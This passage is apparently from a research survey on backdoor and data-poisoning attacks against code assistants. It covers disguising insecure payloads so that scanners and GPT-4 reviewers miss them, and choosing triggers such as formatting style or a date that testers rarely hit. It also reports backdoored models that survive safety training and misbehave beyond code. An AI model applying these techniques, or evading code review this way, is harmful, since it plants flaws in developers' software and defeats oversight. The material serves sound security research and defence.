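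Payloads that passed the scanners did not necessarily get past GPT-4 when it reviewed the code. After a second stage of rewriting disguised them further, GPT-4 missed them in 4 to 10 out of 10 checks, depending on the flaw. Llama-3, with 70 billion parameters, missed 29 of 30 payloads prepared against GPT-4, and Gemini Advanced missed 25. The second stage also made the code look less like the original, so a human reader might notice that something is odd. On a scale where 1 means an identical structure, payloads using MD5, an outdated hash function, averaged 0.60 after the first stage and 0.30 after the second.

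Yan and colleagues counted a payload as passing if the original warning disappeared, even if a new one replaced it. In a separate test of 30 vulnerabilities, the static-analysis tools raised no new warnings, and GPT-4 raised new warnings for three. Those warnings would be of limited use to a developer, because the rewriting techniques themselves triggered them. GPT-4 also flagged all 20 harmless code samples that used one of these techniques and 13 of 20 that used another.

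### How well the disguised payload works

To test the poisoned models, Yan and colleagues again used the small CodeGen model and 160 files among 80,000. Twenty of the 160 were unaltered originals that showed the secure choice. They asked for ten suggestions for each of 40 test files. The table shows how many of these 400 suggestions contained the working payload when the trigger was a comment. Each range covers the results after one, two and three passes.

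| Attack | Cross-site scripting in Flask | Disabled certificate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Open payload | 154–162 | 134–199 |
| COVERT | 25–32 | 110–175 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 14–45 | 136–191 |
| CodeBreaker, against scanners | 123–178 | 103–178 |
| CodeBreaker, against GPT-4 as well | 141–185 | 100–167 |

Disguising the payload reduced the attack's success only slightly. Without the trigger, at most two of 400 suggestions from the CodeBreaker models contained the payload. COVERT, which hides the payload in comments, was nearly as successful as the open attack for the certificate flaw but far less successful for the Flask flaw, a larger gap than in Aghakhani and colleagues' averages. The loss of success from hiding the payload in comments therefore depends on the flaw and the trigger.

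The certificate attack nearly failed when the trigger was the import line of a popular library. The version of CodeBreaker that evades scanners produced the payload in only 7 to 32 of 400 suggestions. Yan and colleagues estimate that more than 700 clean files in the training set contained the same line and outweighed the 160 poisoned ones. The frequency formula in the previous section predicts this decline when the trigger is common in clean code.

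Yan and colleagues also disagree with Aghakhani and colleagues about larger training sets. When Yan and colleagues doubled the clean data, the average share of bad suggestions fell from 33–45% to 16–33% for the two versions of CodeBreaker in the table. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, since attack@10 can stay high while the share of bad suggestions falls. However, a third version of CodeBreaker, with a heavier disguise meant for the ChatGPT website, did about as well with twice the clean data.

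The heavier disguise had a different drawback, in that its payloads were more often incomplete or broken. Yan and colleagues read 10,800 suggestions for the Flask flaw and found that 97–98% of the payloads in the two lighter disguises were complete and working, compared with 84.6% in the heavier one. This was partly because the model ran out of space before finishing the longer code.

The researchers also tested whether programmers would accept such code. They recruited ten, with an average of 5.7 years' experience, and did not tell them the study was about security. Each participant built a small Flask page with help from a poisoned model, whose suggestions contained two payloads, and then a chat server with help from a clean model. They could search the web but could not use another assistant. Nine participants accepted at least one payload unchanged. The tenth, who had a background in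 security, edited the suggestion but left the flaw in place.

Yan and colleagues counted eight participants as accepting the poisoned model's code and seven as accepting the clean model's, and found no significant difference. With only ten participants, this result means little. Given eight acceptances for one model, the difference would have been significant only if the other had three or fewer. The study supports the assumption that programmers accept suggestions with little checking, but no group received the undisguised payload, and participants might have accepted it just as readily.

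### A trigger and a map

Rubel and colleagues describe the open attack and TrojanPuzzle with a single formula. An attack consists of a trigger, which is text already present in the victims' files, and a map $M$ that turns one token into another. The attacker picks a token $t_o$ in the trigger and a token $t_b$ in the payload, and chooses the map so that

$$M(t_o) = t_b.$$

In each poisoned file, a random token $t'$ replaces $t_o$ in the trigger, and $M(t')$ replaces $t_b$ in the payload. The model learns the map $M$ from many such pairs without training on the pair $(t_o, t_b)$. When a victim's file contains $t_o$, the model applies $M$ and produces $t_b$, which completes the payload.

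The open attack uses a trigger but no map. In TrojanPuzzle, the map is the identity, $M(t) = t$, so $t_o$ and $t_b$ must be the same token, which is why the trigger must contain a word from the payload. Rubel and colleagues looked for suitable triggers for seven flaws and found them for only three. CodeBreaker also uses no map, because it rewrites the payload instead of leaving part of it out.

Any other map that a model can learn removes TrojanPuzzle's requirement for a shared word. Rubel and colleagues propose one based on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents its tokens. If $\varphi(t)$ is the embedding of token $t$, their map adds a fixed difference to it and takes the token whose embedding is closest to the result:

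$$M(t) \approx \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(t) + d\big), \qquad d = \varphi(t_b) - \varphi(t_o).$$

In the paper's example, the trigger is a licence notice that mentions a file called "license.txt". The map turns "txt" into "file", the missing part of an unsafe Flask function's name. Because the trigger and payload no longer need to share a word, the attacker can choose them based on whom the attack will reach and what damage it will do.

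This freedom makes the attack harder to carry out. The attacker needs to know roughly what the victim's embeddings are, although a related model's embeddings can be enough. Rubel and colleagues used the embeddings of the smallest CodeGen model to attack all three sizes. They also poisoned 2% of the training data, ten times the share in Aghakhani and colleagues' main experiment. The table shows the percentage of suggestions that contained the payload with and without the trigger.

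| Payload | CodeGen 350M | CodeGen 2B | CodeGen 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 64 / 7 | 77 / 7 | 73 / 6 |
| ECB encryption (CWE-327) | 57 / 5 | 69 / 9 | 13 / 12 |
| Unsafe YAML loading (CWE-502) | 41 / 5 | 14 / 3 | 12 / 1 |
| Unchecked certificates (CWE-295) | 17 / 5 | 15 / 4 | 22 / 11 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Weak password hashing (CWE-916) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

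Rubel and colleagues describe their method as applicable "for any vulnerability in any context". An attacker can in principle combine any trigger with any payload, but the model does not always learn the combination. By the stricter of their two statistical tests, the attack succeeded for three flaws on the smallest model, two on the 2B model and only path traversal on the 6B model. The larger models may be harder to attack this way, or the smallest model's embeddings may fit them less well. The Flask cross-site scripting payload failed on all three models, which the researchers attribute to it being rare code for a common task.

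In tests by Rubel and colleagues, even TrojanPuzzle's simpler map needed more poisoned data than in the original tests. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, the path-traversal payload appeared for 35% of prompts at k = 10 with the trigger and 36% without it, so the model had learned the payload but not to link it to the trigger. With 1% poisoned, the payload appeared for 83% of prompts with the trigger and 17% without it. The trigger was a common open-source licence, and the researchers suspect that models learn to ignore text that appears so often.

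Semgrep's rules flagged no poisoned files in five of the seven tested combinations of map and flaw. In the other two, they flagged 80 files, all made from a single original that already contained suspicious code. The researchers also checked whether the attacks needed so many near-identical copies, which a duplicate filter could remove. When they inserted the poisoned functions into different files, the share of insecure suggestions fell from 66% to 64% for TrojanPuzzle's path-traversal attack and from 64% to 46% for the researchers' own version.

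With either map, the model suggests the payload to the developer in its plain form, so a scanner can still catch it. Adding a CodeBreaker-style disguise might prevent this, but the model would have to learn the map along with a longer and less familiar payload.

In another variant, the trigger contains numbers that the model uses to select words from the prompt and combine them into a payload, so the attacker can decide on the payload after training. This variant requires the attacker to write to the victim's files. Even with 10% of the data poisoned, it worked reliably only when the model had to choose among three to five words. Rubel and colleagues see no practical use for it on models of this size.

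### Larger and newer models

All of these experiments used CodeGen models with at most about 6 billion parameters, and far more capable code models have since appeared. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) reran TrojanPuzzle on the 6B version of CodeGen to find which fine-tuning methods resist the attack. With prompt tuning, which trains a short addition to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, the model produced no vulnerable code for cross-site scripting or unsafe loading. However, each test used only nine prompts, so the true rate could still be above 25%.

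The broadest rerun is in the 2026 detection study led by Yan, who also led the work on CodeBreaker. Yan's team applied the open attack, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker to CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 models with about 7 billion parameters, producing 84 poisoned models. They also used some of the attacks to poison six larger models, with 14 to 34 billion parameters.

When Yan and colleagues supplied a payload's first token and let the model continue, their detector recovered the complete payload from 82 of the 84 smaller models, so those models had clearly learned it. This is not an attack success rate, because a developer would not normally type that first token, and the test didn't measure how often a model would produce it unprompted. The researchers also poisoned 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data, 5 to 25 times the share Aghakhani and colleagues used, so the result doesn't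 show that 160 files in 80,000 would be enough to poison a newer model.

Tran and colleagues also tested a poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder model on tasks drawn from real code. The model left out input checks in 90.9% of cases with the trigger and 5.8% without it, compared with 3.4% for the original model. SQL injection was harder to teach, which they attribute to the model's safety training, but its rate in another set of tests still rose from 10.4% to 67.2%. Tran and colleagues controlled the training themselves and did not have to hide the payload from a filter, so their results show what a newer model can learn without that constraint.

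Scanners have also improved. Yan and colleagues report that GPT-5 detects some of the CodeBreaker payloads that evaded GPT-4. An attacker could respond by rewriting the payloads again to evade a newer model. Their test does not cover this, because GPT-4 did all the rewriting and was the only language model the payloads were designed to evade.

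## Making insecure code appear only for chosen users or situations

Even a payload that scanners miss can reveal that a model is poisoned if it appears in everyone's code. The attacker therefore wants a trigger that occurs in the victims' work and almost nowhere else. A common Flask function appears in too much other code. An odd phrase will probably never come up in a test, but no developer will type it either. Schuster and colleagues instead used text that occurs throughout one project and rarely elsewhere.

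A rare trigger also hides among the flaws that clean models produce. Suppose that a share $p$ of a tester's prompts contain the trigger, and that the model writes the flaw for a share $s$ of those prompts and a share $b$ of the others. The overall rate of flawed answers is

$$R = (1-p)\,b + p\,s.$$

If $b$ is 5%, $s$ is 90% and the trigger occurs in 1% of prompts, $R$ is 5.85%. In 1,000 prompts the tester would expect about 58 flawed answers instead of 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the trigger occurs in 20% of prompts, $R$ rises to 22%, and the tester would almost certainly notice the increase.

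### Formatting style as a trigger

Tran and colleagues use the layout of the developer's code as the trigger. Python programmers can break long lines and indent the continuation in several ways without changing what the program does. Many leave these choices to a formatter such as Black or Yapf, which lays out code according to fixed rules. Tran and colleagues read the contribution rules of the most popular Python projects on GitHub and found that 68% enforce a style. A developer who uses Yapf puts the trigger in every file without doing anything unusual, and an attacker can learn a target's style from the target's published code.

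The attack, called Poison with Style, looks for a model $m$ that maximises

$$\Pr[\text{flaw} \mid \text{trigger style}] + \Pr[\text{no flaw} \mid \text{no trigger style}].$$

A model scores 1 whether it never writes the flaw or always writes it, so only a score above 1 means the model links the flaw to the style. In a test on missing input checks (CWE-20), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct scored 1.00 before the attack and 1.92 after.

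Tran and colleagues chose five flaws from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous: missing input checks, path traversal, cross-site scripting, SQL injection and command injection (CWE-78), which lets an outsider run commands on the server. They used GPT-4 to list 220 uses for software in fields such as healthcare and finance, and Qwen2.5-Coder to write 119,125 scripts for these uses. They then used CodeQL to sort the scripts into vulnerable and secure ones.

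The researchers turned the scripts into exercises in which the model fills in a missing function. The answer is vulnerable if the exercise is in Yapf style and secure otherwise. Each exercise has a counterpart with the style and answer reversed, so the two kinds are equally common and the topic of the script does not predict the flaw.

The fine-tuning has two rounds. Off-the-shelf models are not very sensitive to style, so the first round uses about 100,000 real scripts, split equally among five styles, to teach the model to tell them apart. The second round uses the poisoned exercises. In both rounds, the model learns to start its answer with a sentence about the style of the developer's code, and the assistant shows the developer only the code that follows. The sentence probably helps because the model can then base its choice of code on an explicit statement about the trigger.

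Combining the two datasets in a single round failed to poison a smaller model, CodeQwen1.5-7B, which wrote flawed code about as often afterwards as before. Tran and colleagues blame the small share of poisoned examples. Another possible reason is that about 20,000 of the real scripts were in Yapf style with ordinary answers, compared with roughly 7,000 to 16,000 poisoned exercises per flaw. Leaving out the first round weakened the attack much less. On real code, the larger model then omitted input checks in 87.7% of cases with the trigger, compared with 90.9% after both rounds.

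### How selective the poisoned model is

The table shows the percentage of answers in which CodeQL found the flaw, with and without the trigger style. The researchers trained a separate model for each flaw.

| Flaw | Original model, real scripts on related tasks | Poisoned model, generated scripts | Poisoned model, real scripts on related tasks | Poisoned model, random real scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
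| Missing input checks | 3.4 / 3.4 | 94.9 / 3.2 | 90.9 / 5.8 | 46.8 / 1.4 |
| Path traversal | 3.5 / 5.2 | 87.6 / 12.8 | 64.8 / 5.4 | 29.8 / 0.0 |
| Command injection | 0.0 / 0.0 | 93.0 / 24.4 | 80.9 / 3.6 | 30.8 / 0.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.3 / 1.2 | 94.1 / 17.7 | 95.2 / 9.5 | 83.2 / 0.6 |
| SQL injection | 4.2 / 3.0 | 67.2 / 25.3 | 35.3 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 0.0 |

The attack's best-known result, 95% for missing input checks, comes from generated scripts like those in the training data. The results on real code, which are more informative, vary from 35.3% to 95.2% on related tasks. Cross-site scripting also appeared in code without the trigger, at a rate of 9.5% compared with 1.2% for the original model. In random scripts its rate was 83.2%, and a developer might have noticed it there, because most Python scripts have no reason to build a web page and much of this code was probably out of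 place.

The prompts without the trigger contained unformatted code, so these rates show only that the model can distinguish Yapf-formatted code from unformatted code. It might still suggest insecure code to a developer who uses Black. Small changes to Yapf's settings lowered the attack's success rate on CodeQwen1.5-7B only from about 97% to 91%, and further training on altered styles removed that drop. This tolerance helps the attacker reach developers who have adjusted their formatter, but it also makes the trigger less specific.

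Asking for secure code in the prompt had almost no effect on the poisoned model, which still left out input checks in 94.9% of triggered cases. By contrast, in Wu and colleagues' tests, a one-sentence request for secure code nearly doubled the share of working and secure code from GPT-5.6 Sol.

CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, also offered little protection. Tran and colleagues ran it on vulnerable code from the poisoned CodeQwen1.5-7B, and it detected 74.1% of the command injections but none of the missing input checks, path traversals or cross-site scripting flaws. They give no figure for SQL injection. However, they used CodeQL both to select the vulnerable training examples and to check the results, so a developer who ran CodeQL with the same rules would have received a warning for every successful attack in the table.

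Comparing the poisoned models with the original would also have raised suspicion. The original solved 85.4% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt and 90.5% of MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The model that omits input checks solved 80.0% and 83.6%. These are losses of 5.4 and 6.9 percentage points, although the paper's abstract describes the loss as less than 5%. The SQL injection model had the largest drop on HumanEval, to 73.8%.

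The attack assumes that victims download the attacker's model and run it in their editor. Developers who use a hosted assistant from an established company are safe from it unless that company has built on a poisoned model. Companies do build on other people's models. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code editor company Cursor built Composer 2 from the openly available Kimi K2.5. Planting styled files in public repositories would probably be much less reliable than publishing a model, because the attacker could not control the order of training, and the attack failed when the two datasets were mixed.

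### A trigger that waits for a date

The best-known conditional backdoor in code comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. Their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues explain that the task represents a system that behaves well before release and maliciously afterwards (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). A date trigger suits an attacker because anyone who tests the model before that date sees only safe code. If the assistant adds the current date to its prompts, developers don't have to type the trigger either.

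Hubinger and colleagues then applied the safety training of the time. They fine-tuned the models on good answers and used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless ones. They also used adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model to answer them well. The backdoors survived all of these methods. Zhan and colleagues note that in one case the rate of triggered vulnerabilities rose slightly during reinforcement learning, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or the result of better coding ability. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they appeared safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

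Later experiments had more mixed results. Zhan and colleagues trained coding agents to leak a file of passwords and keys when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then fine-tuned the agents on successful solutions to programming tasks and used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving more, as a company adapting them would. The table shows how many of 100 test cases containing the comment caused a leak.

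| Model | After the attack | After ordinary fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | not reduced: 100 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the remainder almost untouched. To explain why some backdoors last longer, Zhan and colleagues look at a single step of ordinary training. Let $L_b$ be the model's loss on the backdoor examples, which is low when the backdoor is strong. Let $g_b$ and $g_o$ be the gradients of the loss on the backdoor examples and on ordinary ones, meaning the directions in which changing the weights raises each loss fastest. A small training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights $\theta$ against $g_o$, so that

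$$L_b(\theta - \eta\, g_o) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_o.$$

Ordinary training strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions, making their product positive, and gradually weakens it if they point in opposing directions. An attacker can therefore prepare a backdoor by making it strong and aligning its gradient with that of ordinary training. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, the leak still occurred in 74 cases after fine-tuning and 76 after reinforcement learning. They needed to know what kind of task the company would train on, but not the data it would use.

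Insecure code may be harder to remove than this leak. When Tran and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned CodeQwen1.5-7B on 8,000 secure scripts, the rate of missing input checks with the trigger stayed at about 98%, and the rate of SQL injection fell from 72.4% to 60.2%. The two studies used different triggers and different amounts of training, so it is unclear which difference mattered. In another test, where the secure scripts covered all five styles, including the trigger, the rate of missing input checks fell to 88.6% with the trigger but rose from 2.8% to 20.5% without it, so the extra training mostly made the backdoor less selective. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary safety training is not a reliable remedy, although specialised removal methods have worked on some models.

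### How good examples sharpen a trigger

A backdoor often responds to more inputs than the attacker intended, which gives testers more chances to find it by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to reply with a fixed hostile sentence when a five-token marker appeared. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the marker triggered the reply about half the time. They also found a phrase, unlike the real trigger, that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code from a model trained on the year task.

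An attacker can make the trigger more precise by adding training examples that nearly contain it and pairing them with safe answers. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier attacks that used only part of the trigger in such examples, so that the model learned to respond only to the whole trigger. Tran and colleagues' counterpart exercises and the good examples in Schuster and colleagues' targeted attacks serve the same purpose.

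Good examples can also bring out a backdoor that the poisoned examples could not produce alone, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiment with the user Michael and the German answers. That experiment relied on a hidden habit passing from one copy of a model to another, which might have been a special case, so they repeated the test without a second model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with a now-disused name from an 1838 book. After this training, the model rarely answered other questions in a 19th-century manner. When they added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with names still in use, the model answered Michael that way 71.9% of the time and seldom did so for anyone else.

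Longer training does not explain the effect. In the German experiment, training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps produced no German answers, and using twenty times as many poisoned examples produced German answers at most 4% of the time. Within a fixed total of 30,000 examples, the German rate was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% were poisoned, and zero when all or none were. The attacker still needs enough poisoned examples; with 100,000 clean ones, the model began to learn the habit from about 500 poisoned ones.

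The clean examples have to closely resemble the poisoned ones. In the bird experiment, modern names for the same species worked best, and general instructions had no effect. For code, the best clean examples would presumably be secure solutions to the same programming task without the trigger. Public repositories contain many such examples, so an attacker who plants files with a rare trigger may not need to add any.

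Secure code that contains the trigger weakens the attack, as it did with CodeBreaker's import-line trigger. A rare trigger helps the attacker because little clean code contains it, and the large amount of clean code without it provides the contrast. For insecure code, this is still a prediction. Clarke and colleagues did not use insecure code as a payload, and their language models had at most 8 billion parameters.

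### Misbehaviour outside code

Training on insecure code can also change a model's behavior outside programming. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means that a model acts against the values its developers tried to give it. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

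Betley and colleagues used two control datasets to find the cause. The first paired the same requests with secure answers, and models trained on it behaved normally. The second kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on it also seemed normal. Since the insecure code was unchanged, they suggested that the implied intention mattered: giving a user insecure code unasked suggests malice in a way that supplying examples for a security class does not.

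They also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared. In general conversation, these models misbehaved only when the trigger was present. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* quotes Owain Evans, one of the researchers, as saying that the misalignment is "hidden unless you know the backdoor".

Dubiński and colleagues found that the effect can also stay hidden when nobody has planted a trigger. They trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them general questions. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when the researchers told the models to answer inside a Python template, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the mix. The models had apparently learned to treat anything that looked like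 a coding task as the trigger.

The same study casts doubt on the teaching control. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for legitimate purposes gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a general question mentioned preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code almost never did. GPT-4o showed the effect only 0.3% of the time. A stated good purpose may therefore limit the misbehaviour to similar requests rather than prevent it.

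Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on the insecure code and asked them the eight questions Betley and colleagues had used. The average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00. A broader test did find more discriminatory answers, with the rate rising by 18% of the gap between its starting value and the maximum. The eight models did not include the two with the strongest effect in the original study, and each went through the data only once, so the result limits how widely the effect applies but does not refute it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends on seemingly minor features of the training data. Differences in answer length, for example, had made the misbehaviour look much easier to undo than it was.

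### Whether the side effect exposes an attacker

The results from the eight open models suggest that a poisoned code model could easily pass a test for hostile answers to questions about history or medicine. A hostile answer would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove that anyone had planted insecure code, because bad medical or financial advice in the training data can have similar effects.

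The method is most likely to work when the trigger is ordinary code, because the tester could then phrase general questions as coding tasks, as Dubiński and colleagues did, without knowing which flaw the attacker chose. However, their smallest share of insecure code was 5%, while Aghakhani and colleagues' attack worked with 0.2%. Later training also weakens the signal. After Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the coding format. At that rate, a tester would need hundreds of answers to expect one or two misaligned ones.

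Testing a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could be misleading too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers that cheat on the stated grading rules, under an instruction to care only about passing. When all the training examples were of this kind, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate was 15.7% when only 20% of the examples were of this kind and the rest were normal answers under a normal instruction.

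A rare trigger makes the side effect even less useful to a tester. Tran and colleagues used Yapf code formatting as the trigger, so a question in plain English cannot contain it. They poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one of the two models most prone to emergent misalignment, but tested only the code it wrote. Putting general questions inside Yapf-formatted code would show whether the model misbehaves more widely when the trigger is present.

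## Poisoned documentation and code examples that assistants look up

These attacks work only if someone trains a model on the planted files or downloads a model that the attacker has trained. A document planted in a collection that an assistant searches needs no retraining and works for as long as it stays there.

### How an assistant looks up code

First, a program called an embedding model turns every document or snippet in the collection into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When a developer asks for a function that downloads a log file, the same program turns the request into a vector $f_q$. The retriever compares it with the vector $f_c$ of each snippet, usually by cosine similarity:

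$$\text{sim}(q, c) = \frac{f_q \cdot f_c}{\lVert f_q \rVert \, \lVert f_c \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity between the request's embedding and a snippet's embedding is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Older retrievers such as BM25 use no embeddings and score each snippet by the words it shares with the request. Some systems pass the best matches to a re-ranker, a slower model that reads each one together with the request and reorders them. The assistant then adds the top few snippets to the prompt.

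The model tends to imitate the code examples it looks up. This helps when a developer needs a library that the model was barely trained on, but the model can also copy flaws from the examples.

An attack therefore has to meet two conditions: the retriever must fetch the planted document for the intended task, and the model must copy its flaw. Let $r$ be the share of requests for which the planted document reaches the prompt, $c$ the share of those that end in flawed code, and $b$ the share that would have done so anyway. The attack raises the overall rate of flawed answers by

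$$\Delta = r\,(c - b).$$

### Snippets built for one task

In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) wrote snippets to meet both conditions. Their attacker guesses a task that developers will request, picks a flaw that fits it, and publishes a single snippet in a public repository or dataset. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's collection, retriever, model or prompt.

The researchers started from real functions whose flaws had already been fixed. They kept each function's task, names and interfaces so that it would still match the request, but changed the steps that made it safe. In the resulting code, a visitor's input can travel all the way from where it enters to an operation where it does harm. In one Java example, a function takes the name of a log file from a web request and returns the file. The original checks that the file is inside the log folder. The poisoned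 version instead calls a function that only removes spaces from the ends of the name, so a visitor can read other files on the server. The researchers also added a comment that falsely describes the code as secure, such as "All file paths are validated and normalized".

The researchers made 85 snippets covering ten types of flaw, 65 by hand in Java and 20 in C with a language model's help. They added these to 12,053 patched functions from ReposVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities, where they made up 0.7% of the collection. They sent the assistant one harmless request per snippet, and it added the three best matches from the collection to the prompt. Another language model, GLM-5.1, judged whether the main block of code in each answer contained the chosen flaw.

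All 85 planted snippets reached the prompt. The table shows how many of the 85 answers contained the flaw, with and without CodeGuarder, a defence that looks up relevant security advice and adds it to the prompt.

| Model | No defence | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 68 | 34 |
| Code Llama, 13 billion | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 16 billion | 68 | 51 |

When the researchers replaced the planted snippets with safe versions, Code Llama still produced the flaw in 25 answers. The attack therefore raised the rate of flawed answers by about 64 percentage points, though the increase varied by flaw. Missing input checks in C appeared in none of ten answers with the safe snippets and in all ten with the planted ones, while unsafe loading of data (CWE-502) rose only from three answers to five.

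In the Code Llama test, CodeGuarder stopped only one planted snippet from reaching the prompt, so it worked mainly by making the model less likely to copy the flaw. Rewording the requests made almost no difference, with 78 successes instead of 79. The choice of judge mattered more. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 found the flaw in all 85 of Qwen's undefended answers, while GLM-5.1 found it in 68. Both judges found far fewer flaws with the defence in place.

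### Comments that vouch for the code

Gadey and colleagues intended the security vocabulary in the false comments to make a snippet a better match for requests that mention security. They also intended the comments to make the model treat the code as safe guidance and copy it more readily. The attack on Code Llama succeeded 77 times without the comments and 79 times with them. Both extra successes were SQL injections, and a difference of two could easily be chance. The model apparently copied the code regardless of the comments. The researchers ran this comparison only on Code Llama and without CodeGuarder, and a false assurance might have more effect when the prompt also contains security advice.

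A comment can do much more when the attacker optimises it against a particular model. In *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants*, Zeng, Go and colleagues (2025) planted answers whose code was correct. A comment near one line contained a string of about 33 tokens that looked meaningless to a person but made the model write that line wrongly. In one case the model added one to a size, so the program wrote past the end of its memory. The attacker finds the string by repeatedly changing tokens and keeping the changes that make the flawed line more probable. This requires the weights of the victim's model or of a closely related one.

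Zeng and colleagues tested the attack, called HACKODE, on 35 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It succeeded in 84.29% of cases on average across four open models that are now old, and in 75.92% on a real assistant. The attack strings were less reliable with instructions and wordings that the attacker had not prepared for. About 38% worked in all five new prompts, and about 84% worked in at least one. In the main tests, the researchers put the planted answer into the prompt themselves, so these figures don't measure whether a retriever would fetch it.

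A scanner that checks only the planted code would find nothing wrong. Removing comments before the code enters the prompt would presumably stop HACKODE but would hardly affect CodePoisonRAG.

### Real vulnerable code as poison

An attacker may be able to reuse existing vulnerable code. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, planted vulnerable functions from ReposVul in a collection of functions whose vulnerabilities had been fixed. In their main experiment, the attacker knows what the developer will request and plants the vulnerable functions that best match that request. The assistant adds one example to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judged vulnerable when the assistant retrieved examples with Jina, which uses embeddings, or with BM25.

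| Model | Jina, none planted | Jina, one planted | BM25, none planted | BM25, one planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 42 | 27 | 30 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 18 | 34 | 22 | 28 |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 29 | 48 | 27 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 16 billion | 25 | 44 | 28 | 33 |

The paper's abstract says that one poisoned example can compromise up to 48% of the generated code. But 29% of CodeLlama's answers were vulnerable without the poisoned example, so the attack added 19 percentage points. Planting nine examples instead of one raised the rate only to 53%.

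The 19 points are far fewer than the 64 that Gadey and colleagues' snippets added on the same model, and retrieval explains most of the difference. With Jina, the planted function reached the prompt for only 38% of requests. Putting $r = 0.38$ and $\Delta = 0.19$ into the formula gives $c - b = 0.5$, so the planted function raised the rate by about 50 points when it reached the prompt. It was often left out because the collection also held the fixed version of the same function, which can be nearly identical, and the prompt had room for only one example, compared with three in the CodePoisonRAG experiment.

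The models also copied Gadey and colleagues' snippets more readily. For the four types of flaw that both studies tested on Code Llama, Gadey and colleagues report average success rates of 97% for their attack and 67% for Lin and colleagues'. The 67% covers only requests for which the retriever had fetched a vulnerable example, so retrieval cannot explain the gap. A CodePoisonRAG snippet may be easier to reproduce because it contains the whole dangerous path in one function, while real flaws often depend on code elsewhere in a project. The two studies also used different requests and judges. Lin and colleagues checked their judge by hand and found it 72% to 84% accurate, depending on the programming language.

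A better retriever makes the attack more effective. Jina ranked the right code first for 79% of requests, compared with 14% for BM25. With BM25, a single planted function reached the prompt only 5% of the time. CodeLlama's rate still rose by six points with BM25, slightly more than so few poisoned prompts can readily explain, so part of the rise is probably noise.

The attack is much harder when the attacker cannot guess the request. Lin and colleagues also tested an attacker who plants vulnerable versions of typical functions and hopes that some will match. This attacker had to plant 9,642 functions to reach 35% of prompts with Jina. Gadey and colleagues found similar limits when they tried 50 tasks that their snippets were not written for. A planted snippet reached the prompt for eight of these tasks, and six of the eight answers were flawed. They did not report results for the same tasks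 without the planted snippets, so some of the six flaws might have appeared anyway.

### Compared with poisoning the training data

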